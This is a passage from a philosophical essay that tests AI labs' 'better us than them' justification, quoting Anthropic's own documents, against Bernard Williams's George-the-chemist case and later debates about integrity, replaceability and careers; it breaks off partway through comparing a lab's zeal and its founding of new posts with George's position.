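# The "better us than them" argument for safety-focused AI labs, and the integrity objection to it

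## The labs' argument and the chemist's dilemma

The "better us than them" argument is the claim that careful people should build a dangerous technology because less careful people would build it anyway. Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems warn that those systems could do enormous harm, and give this argument as their reason for building them. In 1973, before these companies existed, the English philosopher Bernard Williams told a story about a chemist named George who is offered a weapons job on much the same grounds. Williams used the story to raise what philosophers call the integrity objection, which is roughly that a person may be right to refuse work that goes against his deepest convictions, even if someone worse will then do it.

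George's story comes from *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a debate about the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. J. J. C. Smart defends the theory in one half of the book, and Williams attacks it in the other.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is finding it very hard to get work. His health is not robust, which limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work to support the family, and they have serious trouble arranging care for their small children. All this is harming the family, especially the children. An older chemist who knows the situation says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that he is not too keen on it either,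 but that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster. He admits in confidence that he is offering to help partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with such research. The dilemma is whether George should take the job.

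Some summaries make George a pacifist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* does so and treats his pacifism as the conviction at stake. Williams does not use the word. His George objects to chemical and biological weapons, and later in the essay Williams lists the abolition of chemical and biological warfare among the causes a person might support. A pacifist would turn down any weapons job, whereas Williams's George might have accepted one designing tanks.

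Williams pairs him with Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians, a random group of villagers, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a foreign guest, the privilege of killing one of the prisoners himself. If Jim accepts, the others go free, and if he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers beg him to accept.

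Williams thinks a utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and will find both answers obvious. Williams himself thought the answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously right. He was therefore not defending an absolute rule against doing a bad thing that someone else would otherwise do.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has put the AI version of the argument in writing more than once, so its wording is convenient to use here. Other developers have reasoned the same way, some of them earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), researchers concerned about safe AI development broke away from OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a safety-focused lab, meaning a company that builds frontier AI and gives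 reducing AI risk as a main reason for existing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 is now well behind the frontier.

The shortest statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document dated January 2026 that sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic grants there that its position is "peculiar", since it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and is developing it all the same. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead with companies that care less about safety. That sentence packs several claims together. Unpacked, and with the steps that Anthropic supplies elsewhere, the argument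 runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever abstains.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise build it.
4. Influencing the outcome requires being at the frontier.
5. Taking part does less harm than it prevents.

Conclusion: so we should build it.

The older chemist's speech to George has nearly the same premises as the labs' argument. He says that the research will go on without George, that it will go worse if a zealot does it, that George is not a zealot, and that George can hold it back only by taking the post. He leaves George to do the calculation in premise 5 himself.

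Both versions rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the person or company had acted otherwise. The older chemist compares George's work with the same work in his rival's hands, rather than with a world free of chemical weapons research, and by that comparison George looks like an improvement. The strength of the comparison depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused it. Williams stipulates that George is fully replaceable by saying the job will "certainly" go to the other man. In real cases, replaceability comes in degrees. If a lab's absence would delay powerful AI by two years, or leave it to a rival with half the money, then the lab is only partly replaceable, even if the technology eventually arrives.

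### What Anthropic offers for each premise

Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives the fullest defence of the premises. Its case that powerful AI is coming rests mostly on the growth of computing power. Researchers, including several future founders of Anthropic, had found that AI models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained on more data, a regularity they called scaling laws. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic guessed that it would grow another thousandfold over the next five years, and judged that the evidence supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It added that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

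This is decent evidence that AI will keep improving as long as somebody pays for the computation. It is weaker evidence that AI will do so "whoever abstains", because the labs that make the argument are among those paying. The same essay says that members of the founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model, so they were part of the trend themselves. The constitution is more guarded and puts the premise in an if-clause, but Anthropic appears to act on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, as showing that it will not slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but anything beyond that has to apply across the industry. Premise 1 is only about one lab abstaining,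 so it could be true even if a halt by all the labs together would work.

Anthropic thinks the outcome depends on who builds very powerful AI systems because nobody knows how to train them to behave well reliably, and competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy ones. Such a system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing dangerous goals or by making innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high. A catastrophic risk here is a risk of harm on the scale of whole societies, and an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its entire future. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

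How much the builder matters, though, depends on how hard safety turns out to be. If safety is easy, Anthropic writes in the 2023 essay, much less is at stake in what it does, because catastrophic failures are unlikely in any case. If safety is essentially impossible, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and a careful company's system would presumably be about as dangerous as a careless one's. The choice of builder could determine the outcome mainly in the intermediate case, where safety is hard but achievable with enough work. Anthropic does see a role for itself in the worst case, which is to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm". But it concedes that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so the alarm could come late.

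The essay supports the claim to greater care with examples of Anthropic's conduct and plans. Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It generally did not publish research meant to make models more capable. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met. In its prospectus, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company similarly describes taking a "different approach from that of a typical company". All this is the company's account of itself. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, the researcher Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive because it contains almost nothing about incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees would all have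 strong reasons to speed up, and that a claim that they will resist them needs a long justification. That seems right, and good intentions in 2023 could not have provided that justification. The claim is also that Anthropic is more careful than other labs, so evidence about Anthropic alone cannot establish it.

Anthropic gives several reasons for a careful lab to be at the frontier instead of studying smaller models or other companies' models from outside. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds that querying someone else's model over the internet is not enough, because research on a model's internal workings, or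 on how training changes it, requires developing such systems in-house.

These arguments support having frontier models, but on their own they do not show that a lab must sell them. Anthropic's case for selling them is that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The funding claim is easy to believe. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on the computing capacity to train and run models. Few labs could raise that much without customers or very patient investors. But a company that depends on customers and investors may not stay free to be careful, which leads back to Matuschak's complaint.

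Premise 5, that taking part does less harm than it prevents, has the least support of the five. Anthropic acknowledges the danger that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It weighs this against the risk that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It describes the choice as a balancing act but does not say which harm is greater or how to measure either. Matuschak points out the same gap by asking how Anthropic's actions will affect other labs and whether those labs will pay any attention to its safety work. Participation prevents more harm if rivals copy the safety research, and causes more if they respond by racing harder.

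The downsides of taking part may also grow over time. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. CBS News quotes David Hsu, who teaches technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, as saying that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Even if the benefits of building outweighed the downsides in 2021, they may not now, so a lab that relies on premise 5 has to keep reassessing the balance.

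### Where the integrity objection applies

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, though hard to settle. Judging whether powerful AI would arrive without a given lab means forecasting investment and what rivals would do. Whether it matters who builds it depends on how difficult safety is, and whether one company is more careful than another depends on what the companies do. Whether influence requires frontier models depends on how research and policy work. Someone who raises the integrity objection can grant all four premises for the sake of argument, much as Williams grants the older chemist every fact he asserts.

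Premise 5 combines a factual claim with a moral assumption. How much harm each course would lead to is a matter of fact, even if no one can estimate it well. The moral assumption is that the harm a lab does and the harm it fails to prevent are the same kind of thing and can be added together. The objection challenges both this assumption and the inference marked by "so" in the conclusion. Even if taking part would do less harm, the conclusion follows only if people ought always to choose the course that leaves the least harm in the world, whatever they must do themselves. Williams uses George's case to argue against this principle, which utilitarians accept.

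Anthropic does not quite rely on it either. In a passage about Claude's welfare, it says that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and repeats its bet that participating is better than abstaining. It then adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." The company would not need to say this if it thought the counterfactual excused everything. But accepting responsibility for a choice does not show that the choice was right, and George could also accept full responsibility for taking the job.

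The factual premises and the moral step can fail separately. If premise 1 is false, and powerful AI would not have come without the safety-focused labs, the argument fails regardless of Williams's objection. Even if all five premises are true, his question about George is still open.

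## What the integrity objection says, and the replies to it

In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams attacks the moral assumption in premise 5. He calls it negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He thinks utilitarians must accept it because it follows from consequentialism, the broader view that only results make acts right or wrong.

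### How the argument runs

Consequentialists value states of affairs, meaning ways the world might be. If nothing else matters in the end, who brings a state of affairs about makes no difference in itself. On this view, someone who freely declines to do something, knowing that the outcome will be worse than if he had done it, is responsible for the worse outcome. If George takes the job, the weapons research will go slowly, and if he refuses, his rival will do it faster. George would then be responsible for the faster research, because his rival's choice to do it counts only as one more link in the chain from George's refusal to that outcome.

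Williams can see why people like this view. Most moral outlooks include some principle of impartiality, on which a harm to me is no worse than the same harm to you. Consequentialists also apply the principle to who causes a harm. This makes them look high-minded, but Williams thinks that high-mindedness is part of what is wrong with the view.

Williams resists the argument by looking at whose projects lead to the harm. A more obvious response would be that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and he agrees that this distinction matters, but he finds it too unclear to bear much weight in hard cases. If Jim refuses the captain's offer, twenty people die. Their deaths are, in a thin sense, an outcome of his refusal, since Pedro would not otherwise have shot them all. But Jim does not make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Pedro has intentions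 of his own, and Jim's refusal only leaves him the opportunity to act on them.

Williams uses "project" broadly, to cover wanting food for one's family, a taste for some kind of music, support for a political cause, or a hatred of cruelty. Some projects go so deep that a person builds his life around them, and Williams calls these commitments. Later writers speak of identity-conferring commitments, which are projects or convictions so central that a person who gave them up would lose their sense of who they are. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, uses opera to show how a taste differs from a commitment. Someone may simply like a particular aria, whereas opera has become part of who a person is if she studies the form, keeps up with new productions and argues for its value.

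A utilitarian has one very general project, to bring about the best outcomes. That project would have no content if people had no other projects, because outcomes are good largely when people succeed at things they care about for other reasons. So utilitarians need people to have commitments. When an agent's own commitment conflicts with bringing about the best outcome, a utilitarian will tell him that his satisfaction from it has already been counted, along with everyone else's, and was too small to change the result. Williams thinks this answer is perfectly reasonable for tastes and many other projects, but not for commitments.

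George opposes chemical weapons out of conviction, not for the satisfaction it brings him. Yet on the utilitarian view, what he must do depends on the other candidate's character. George has to make weapons because the other man is keen, and he would have much less reason to take the post if the man were as reluctant as he is. Williams says this turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects, including his own" and whatever decision produces the best result. George's actions no longer come from his convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, that of being whole.

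Williams argues that a utilitarian cannot excuse George from the job by counting how miserable it would make him. If taking the job would be best apart from George's feelings, then by utilitarian standards his guilt rests on a mistake, and a mistaken feeling should not change the decision. To show why utilitarians need that rule, Williams imagines a society whose majority is so prejudiced that the mere presence of a harmless racial minority distresses them. If their distress counts like any other, the total could favour removing the minority. To avoid that result, a utilitarian has to discount feelings that depend on views he thinks irrational, and that means discounting George's guilt too.

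### What Williams leaves open

As Venkatesh points out, Williams later said that he had not been trying to disprove a theory by counterexample, though the utilitarian R. M. Hare read George and Jim that way, as cases in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer and so must be false. Jim could hardly have been meant as a counterexample, since Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right there. He objects that the utilitarian reaches the answer too easily. For Jim, the fact that he would be the one killing somebody ought to be a serious part of the problem, even if he decides to do it.

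The objection is about which considerations count, so it does not settle cases on its own, as Williams acknowledges. Yet he says almost immediately that it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George. He doesn't derive this from anything, but he raises questions that might distinguish George's case from Jim's. One is how far a person's objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. Another is how much it matters that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim, while George's possible victims are hypothetical or in the future. Williams also notes that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, whereas the prisoners have no reason to care about Jim's.

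These differences are real, but they don't seem enough to make George's case easy. Someone who would die in ten years from a gas that the rival developed has as much at stake as a prisoner against the wall, and would presumably beg too if he knew. Williams says that George's situation has the same structure as Jim's "on a smaller scale". If the scale grew, so that George's refusal would very probably lead to many deaths, his case would seem to become more like Jim's. Anyone who uses George's case to argue against a larger enterprise has to address this.

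A consequentialist may also try to explain why Jim and Pedro strike us so differently. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes for *24.231 Ethics* raise the possibility that Jim's act is as wrong as Pedro's but that Jim is less to blame, because his motives are less bad. Smart could not easily use this reply, because he holds that people should praise and blame according to the effects of doing so. Williams objects that blame works largely because people think it is fair, and that it would stop working if they learned that those blaming them cared only about its effect. Someone who believed Smart's theory also could not make much sense of blaming himself.

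### Whether a utilitarian can keep his integrity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the replies to Williams into three main kinds. One is to accept his objection and revise utilitarianism. Samuel Scheffler would relax the theory's impartiality, so that a person may give extra weight to his own projects and commitments. For example, suppose George may give his own losses M times the weight of other people's. If taking the job would cause him a loss L, and refusing it would allow an additional harm H, he may refuse as long as H is no greater than M × L. When M is 1, this is ordinary utilitarianism, and as M grows, George has more freedom to refuse.

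That gives George permission to refuse, but it does not explain why accepting would be wrong, as Williams believes it would be. It also still treats George's conviction as a burden on him. And he loses the permission once H is large enough, which it could be with chemical and biological weapons.

Peter Railton keeps the utilitarian standard but changes what people are supposed to think about. On his view, having the best consequences may be what makes an act right, but it doesn't follow that George should go through life calculating consequences. He may well do more good if he doesn't. Smart had already drawn a similar distinction between what justifies an act and what motivates it. Williams replied that utilitarians have little interest in reproaching people afterwards, so their standard of rightness has to be useful when someone is deciding what to do. If George is told then that the right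 act is the one with the best consequences, he can use this only by asking which act that is, which makes the standard a method of deliberation again.

Smart's rules of thumb do not avoid this problem. He values them mainly because they save time, and Williams compares them to a firm that lets a small loss on a bill go through because stopping the process would cost more. Once someone has stopped and noticed the loss, ignoring it saves nothing. George is in that position, because the older chemist has told him the result of the calculation.

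Railton's defenders can say more in George's favor than Smart could. They can say that the most beneficial character for George to have is one he cannot set aside whenever a calculation goes against it, so a man with the best possible character might be unable to take the job. They would still have to say that his refusal was the wrong act. That may satisfy readers who only wanted the theory to allow for people like George, but Williams wanted to be able to say that George was right.

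In a 2000 paper, Elizabeth Ashford defends the theory as it stands. She accepts that morality can require people to set aside their deepest commitments, but denies that this is a fault. She argues that any plausible moral theory will require this in an emergency, and that emergencies are common in a world with such extremes of wealth and poverty. She also describes "objective integrity", which people have only if they have a sure grasp of their real moral obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people don't use the word this way, since we often say someone has integrity precisely when we think they are wrong about something important and want to give them credit anyway.

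Venkatesh is sympathetic to Ashford but thinks her reply does not address all of Williams's point. Ashford shows that people may have to act against their commitments. On Venkatesh's reading, Williams is worried that someone who really accepts utilitarianism cannot have commitments at all. Such a person must value his projects no more than a stranger's and must regard them as dispensable, so that dropping them is always an option he considers. A committed person can imagine exceptions. If Satan promised untold suffering for humanity unless she gave up her cause, only a fanatic would hold on to it. But in ordinary life she does not consider giving it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Stephen Marrone (2023) has also defended Williams against Ashford's kind of reply.

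Venkatesh ultimately disagrees with Williams, though. In *Against commitment* (Venkatesh, 2022), he argues that people depend on one another so much that several attractive non-utilitarian principles also require us to regard our projects as dispensable. If he is right, Williams's argument against utilitarianism also applies to critics who hold one of those principles.

The third reply is that a committed utilitarian loses no integrity at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the most influential reply and traces it to Spencer Carr, Gregory Trianosky and Jeffrey Blustein. Someone can build their life around utilitarian ideals. If George were a utilitarian of this kind, taking the job would express his deepest conviction, however much he disliked the work. On this view, Williams confuses a utilitarian who gives up something he wants with a non-utilitarian who is persuaded to act like one.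 The non-utilitarian may well lose integrity, but that is not a flaw in utilitarianism.

This seems correct, and Venkatesh accepts that an agent could adopt utilitarianism itself as a project. Whether a person loses integrity by taking a job then depends on what he believed beforehand, so two people could do the same work and only one of them lose integrity. But the reply also makes integrity a weaker defence, because showing that someone acted on his deepest convictions doesn't show that he should have. The philosopher Lynne McFall imagines a utilitarian lover of literature who is willing to kill people to stop them burning books. She would grant him personal integrity, since he lives by his principles, but would not hold him up as a model of moral integrity.

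### The charge of self-indulgence

A less theoretical objection to George is that he is keeping his hands clean at other people's expense. If the weapons will exist anyway, and will be worse without him, his refusal may look self-indulgent. Williams discussed an early form of this charge in 1973, when he considered whether Jim would be guilty of "self-indulgent squeamishness" if he refused. He replied that the charge adds no new consideration. Those who make it are asking Jim to see his horror at killing as an unpleasant feeling he could put up with, but Jim sees it as a sign that killing would be wrong. He may be mistaken about that, but calling him squeamish does not show that he is.

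*Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in Williams's 1981 collection *Moral Luck*, gives a fuller answer. There he defends refusal, and considers only what he calls a reliable choice, where it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He adds in a note that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good result has to be. Some opponents of utilitarianism avoid the problem by insisting that one can never be sure the act will do any good, which he calls "a cop-out".

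Williams then asks what the charge of self-indulgence accuses a person of. Someone who does less good than he might have, for moral reasons, isn't necessarily self-indulgent. A man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty, in a cause that does more harm than good, may be rash or foolish, but nobody would call him self-indulgent. A utilitarian can also be self-indulgent. Williams imagines one who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons somebody who depends on him. We might suspect that what this man cares about is "himself caring about other people", and that his picture of himself as a virtuous utilitarian matters more to him than any of them.

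The charge, then, is about a motive directed at oneself. Williams compares a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A self-indulgent person focuses on expressing his own generosity instead of on what somebody needs, and gets his pleasure from having expressed it. Someone who merely thinks about virtue, by asking what a generous man would do and then doing it, has an odd way of making decisions but isn't indulging himself.

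By this test, George is self-indulgent if he is thinking mostly about being the sort of man who doesn't make weapons, rather than about the weapons and what they do to people. Williams admits that it is hard to tell which motive is operating, in oneself or in anyone else. He also holds that integrity is not a virtue in the way generosity is, because it supplies no motive of its own. A person who acted for the sake of his integrity could only be thinking about himself. People show integrity by acting on their other commitments, so George should be able to state his reason for refusing without mentioning his integrity.

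The test also applies to someone who accepts the job. A chemist who takes it because he likes to think of himself as the one responsible man in a bad laboratory has the same fault as one who refuses it to admire his own moral purity. The charge is therefore not a general reason to take the job.

### MacAskill's two conditions

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but argues that many people who take morally doubtful jobs for good reasons are not in George's position. His argument begins with a graduate called Sophie, who can either work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world at an average of $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career, give two-thirds of it to the best charities she knows of, and live on the same $50,000.

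MacAskill thinks Sophie does much more good by earning and giving, partly because of replaceability. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor and the next candidate would have saved nine, she would save only one extra life a week by taking the job. Somebody would replace her in the lucrative career as well, but that person would probably give away very little. MacAskill guesses, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. On those figures, donating does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or forty, times as much good as working for the charity.

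He then discusses careers he calls morally controversial, such as petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance, which there is typically a strong reason to avoid apart from their consequences. He claims that giving through one of these careers is often better than giving less through an innocuous one. He ranks careers by how strong the altruistic reasons for choosing them are, and does not say that anyone has a duty to take such a job. On harm, he compares Sophie, who works at an oil company, to Jim. He argues that if her work produces no more carbon dioxide than her replacement's would have, she makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

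Reasons of integrity need separate treatment because they concern the worker and would apply even if nobody were worse off. MacAskill gives two conditions under which they don't count against a job. The first is that the worker has no deep commitment opposed to it. A climate campaigner might betray herself by working at an oil company but not at a management consultancy. He adds that many young people have not yet formed deep commitments and are choosing them at the same time as they choose a career.

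The second condition is that the commitment rests on a mistake. Suppose the campaigner hates the idea of working for an oil company because she cares about people and the environment, and such work usually harms both. If she could do more to limit climate change by taking the job and giving away her salary, her hostility to this particular job no longer serves the concern behind it. MacAskill thinks integrity then requires her to revise the commitment.

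MacAskill's test case is Friedrich Engels. Engels opposed capitalism as deeply as anyone, but he worked at his family's capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity this way than he would have by refusing on principle. He wants any integrity-based objection to his view to explain why Engels's conduct was admirable, and doubts that one can.

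Williams's account seems able to explain Engels's case. Engels took the job to serve the communist cause, which was his deepest commitment, so the work was an expression of that commitment. His job also did good only through his pay, which he spent on something else, whereas the older chemist wants George to do good through the weapons research itself, by pursuing it less zealously than his rival would. Someone can think it honourable to earn money in a business he dislikes and still refuse to make the thing he most wants the world to be rid of.

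MacAskill's second condition is harder to reconcile with his view of George. If George opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and he would slow the research down by taking the job, then by the reasoning about the campaigner his refusal is a mistake and integrity requires him to accept. But MacAskill has granted that Williams is right about George. To hold both positions, he has to say that George is committed to not making such weapons himself, and that this commitment is more than a mistaken conclusion from wanting fewer people to suffer from them. This depends on a question Williams had already raised about Jim, whether an objection to killing is just an objection to people being killed. MacAskill's condition leaves that question open, because it only specifies what follows if the answer is yes.

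MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing, and discusses the danger that a worker may burn out, fail or take on her colleagues' values. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, finds these limits inadequate. It argues that replaceability alone could justify any job, including dropping a nuclear bomb, if someone else is willing to do it and you expect to do less harm than they would. MacAskill says in part that morally sensitive people could not bring themselves to take reprehensible jobs. The post replies that people who commit terrible crimes often think well of themselves, and that the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres.

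In the comments below the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposes a clearer boundary. Replaceability can count in favour of a job whose harms are indirect, but not one that involves gross violations of people's rights. The critic responds with a case in which ten hitmen each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own. None is solely responsible for the death, but all ten act reprehensibly. George's job is near this boundary, and philosophers disagree about where it falls. MacAskill lists the arms industry among the merely controversial careers. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, counts both keeping the Mafia's books and developing more lethal agents of microbial warfare as plainly wrong.

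Cholbi also argues that the fact that someone else will do a job can be a reason to leave it to them. He describes Gina, a biochemist who would prefer laboratory research to a lobbying job that could help save hundreds of premature babies a year. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so he asks why the duty to take the job should fall on her. This reasoning does not apply directly to George, because his replacement would do the job in a worse way. But Cholbi also thinks each of us owes a fair share of the work of improving the world. That share is what we would have to do if everyone did their part, and it does not grow when others fail to do theirs. On that view, a rival's excessive zeal cannot by itself create a duty for George to join the laboratory.

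### Accounts of integrity that fit organisations

Williams wrote about individual people. In the essay on self-indulgence he sets aside "dirty hands", the question of what politicians may do in office, partly because they act for others who expect results from them. It is also doubtful whether an organisation could have integrity in his sense. He says that without an identity-conferring commitment a person might see no reason to go on living, and nothing in a company obviously corresponds to that.

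Other philosophers' definitions of integrity depend less on a person's inner life. Cheshire Calhoun (1995) treats it as a social virtue. People with integrity stand for something, which means they stand by their best judgement in front of others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. People lack integrity if they lie about their views, hide them, or abandon them under pressure or for a reward. Fanatics lack it too, because they don't have proper respect for what others think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Calhoun does not make clear how much respect is proper, and people we admire for their integrity have often held out against nearly everyone around them.

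Calhoun's account raises a problem for the older chemist's plan that Williams does not mention. If George takes the job to slow the research, he will probably have to hide his opinion of it from his employer. Calhoun allows that special circumstances can sometimes excuse concealment, and George's may do so. Still, he would give up the chance to say openly that nobody should do the work, and an open refusal would at least let his colleagues know what he thought. An organisation can meet or fail the same standard, since its leaders can state a judgement publicly and anyone can check whether they keep to it when doing so hurts the organisation.

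Gabriele Taylor (1981) regards self-deception as the most basic way to lack integrity. Her example is Casaubon, the clergyman in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* who has spent years on an enormous study of the world's religions. He wants to believe that he can write something important, but at some level he knows he can't. To protect the belief, he keeps his wife Dorothea and others from finding out how little his research has achieved. Cottingham (2010), in *Integrity and Fragmentation*, similarly argues that an integrated life requires self-awareness, which people gain through a complicated process of discovery and not just by introspection.

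George would fail Taylor's test if he took the job to hold back the research, worked as hard as anyone, and kept telling himself he was holding it back. An organisation can also fail it when nobody is lying. Its members may sincerely believe that they are more careful than their rivals while having a strong incentive not to find out whether they are, and they may discourage the people who could tell them. Sincerity is therefore poor evidence of integrity on Taylor's account. Whether they let outsiders check the belief, and how they respond to an unwelcome answer, are better evidence.

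## How far the lab resembles the chemist

In Smart and Williams, Williams admits that examples in moral philosophy tend to restrict the options of the person in them, and he thinks readers might make this complaint about George's case in particular. Examples also tend to skip over how the person got into the situation, though he thinks this applies more to Jim's case. He says that anyone who finds the stories badly flawed in these ways should rework them in a richer form.

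A safety-focused lab's situation differs from George's in two ways. George can only take the job or refuse it, but researchers who worry about AI can also study other companies' models, advise governments or campaign for a halt. George also had no part in setting up the weapons laboratory, whereas members of Anthropic's founding team led the training of GPT-3 before they started the company.

No published work seems to compare George with an AI lab at length. Philosophers who write about George do not discuss AI companies, and people in the AI industry have used other comparisons. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, for example, Saunders imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most tasks.)

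The older chemist's case for George taking the job depends most on two claims: that someone else will fill the post if George refuses it, and that this person would pursue the work with more zeal. The comparison with George is least favorable to the lab on these two points.

| Point | George | A safety-focused lab | Effect on the lab's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeal | Helps by working more slowly than his rival | Has influence only if it keeps pace | Hurts |
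| Vacancy | Fills an existing post | Adds money, talent and a competitor | Hurts founders more than employees |
| Product | A weapon | A general technology with large benefits | Helps, but less than it seems to |
| Commitment | Opposes the work itself | Founders may see safe AI as their deepest project | Weakens the integrity objection, but removes a safeguard |
| Risk and consent | Endangers future victims who have not agreed | Endangers everyone, and few have agreed | Hurts, mainly because of scale |
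| Evidence | Hears about one rival from a colleague | Must predict several rivals and its own future care | Hurts |
| Private gain | A salary his family needs | Shares that gain value if the company succeeds | Hurts its credibility |
| Candour | May have to hide his views | States its views openly | Helps, with a side effect |

### Zeal

The older chemist wants George to take the job because George would advance the research more slowly than the other candidate, and both men think slow progress is the best a chemist in that laboratory can achieve.

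MacAskill's real example of someone who did good in this way is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, making mess kits and later ammunition, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else in his place would have. MacAskill thinks people admire Schindler partly because he saved so many lives, partly because he intended none of the harm, and partly because his inefficiency made many people better off. Anyone who says that working for an immoral organisation is always wrong has to explain why Schindler acted well.

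A lab cannot easily copy Schindler, whose factories could be slow and still serve his purpose of keeping people alive. On Anthropic's own account, a careful lab needs to be at the frontier to do its most useful research and to influence others. If it deliberately worked slowly, it would lose customers, then money, and eventually the influence it was founded to have. But if it keeps pace, the dangerous work goes at least as fast as it would have without the lab.

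A defender can reply that "zeal" covers both speed and carelessness. The distinction hardly matters for George, because he thinks every advance in weapons research makes things worse. In AI development, speed and care can vary independently. A lab might match its rivals' speed while building safer systems, or find safety methods that the rivals then adopt.

This is a fair reply, but it means the lab no longer resembles George. He improves matters just by leaving work undone, which he can be fairly sure of doing. The lab has to add something, so its case depends on whether its safety work succeeds well enough to make up for one more developer moving at full speed.

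### Vacancy

George would fill an existing post, whereas a founder creates new ones. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical history on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives. Leading figures in the AI safety community then recommended that engineers apply to the new company, and wealthy allies invested. Some of those engineers and some of that money might have gone to other AI companies anyway, and OpenAI presumably lost something when the researchers left, but the industry still gained a competitor.

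MacAskill distinguishes two cases of a philanthropist who works as a financial trader and speculates on wheat, which can hurt poor people by making prices less stable. If she avoids the most damaging trades that her replacement would have made, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, because she has reduced a threat that already existed. If she does as much harm as her replacement, or more, he compares her to someone who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. She has then created a threat, so the good she does must be much greater than the harm, and saving 101 people would not justify killing 100 civilians.

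By working slowly, George would reduce an existing threat, whereas a founder risks creating a new one, even if the new company is safer than the old ones. Suppose a single developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then enters, with an even chance of reaching powerful AI first and only a 6% risk of catastrophe if it does. But the competition makes the original developer hurry, which raises its risk to 14% if it gets there first. The overall risk is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 14%, which is still 10%. These figures are invented, and different ones would favour the newcomer. But George's story has no equivalent of the rise from 10% to 14%, because his taking the job does not make anyone else work faster.

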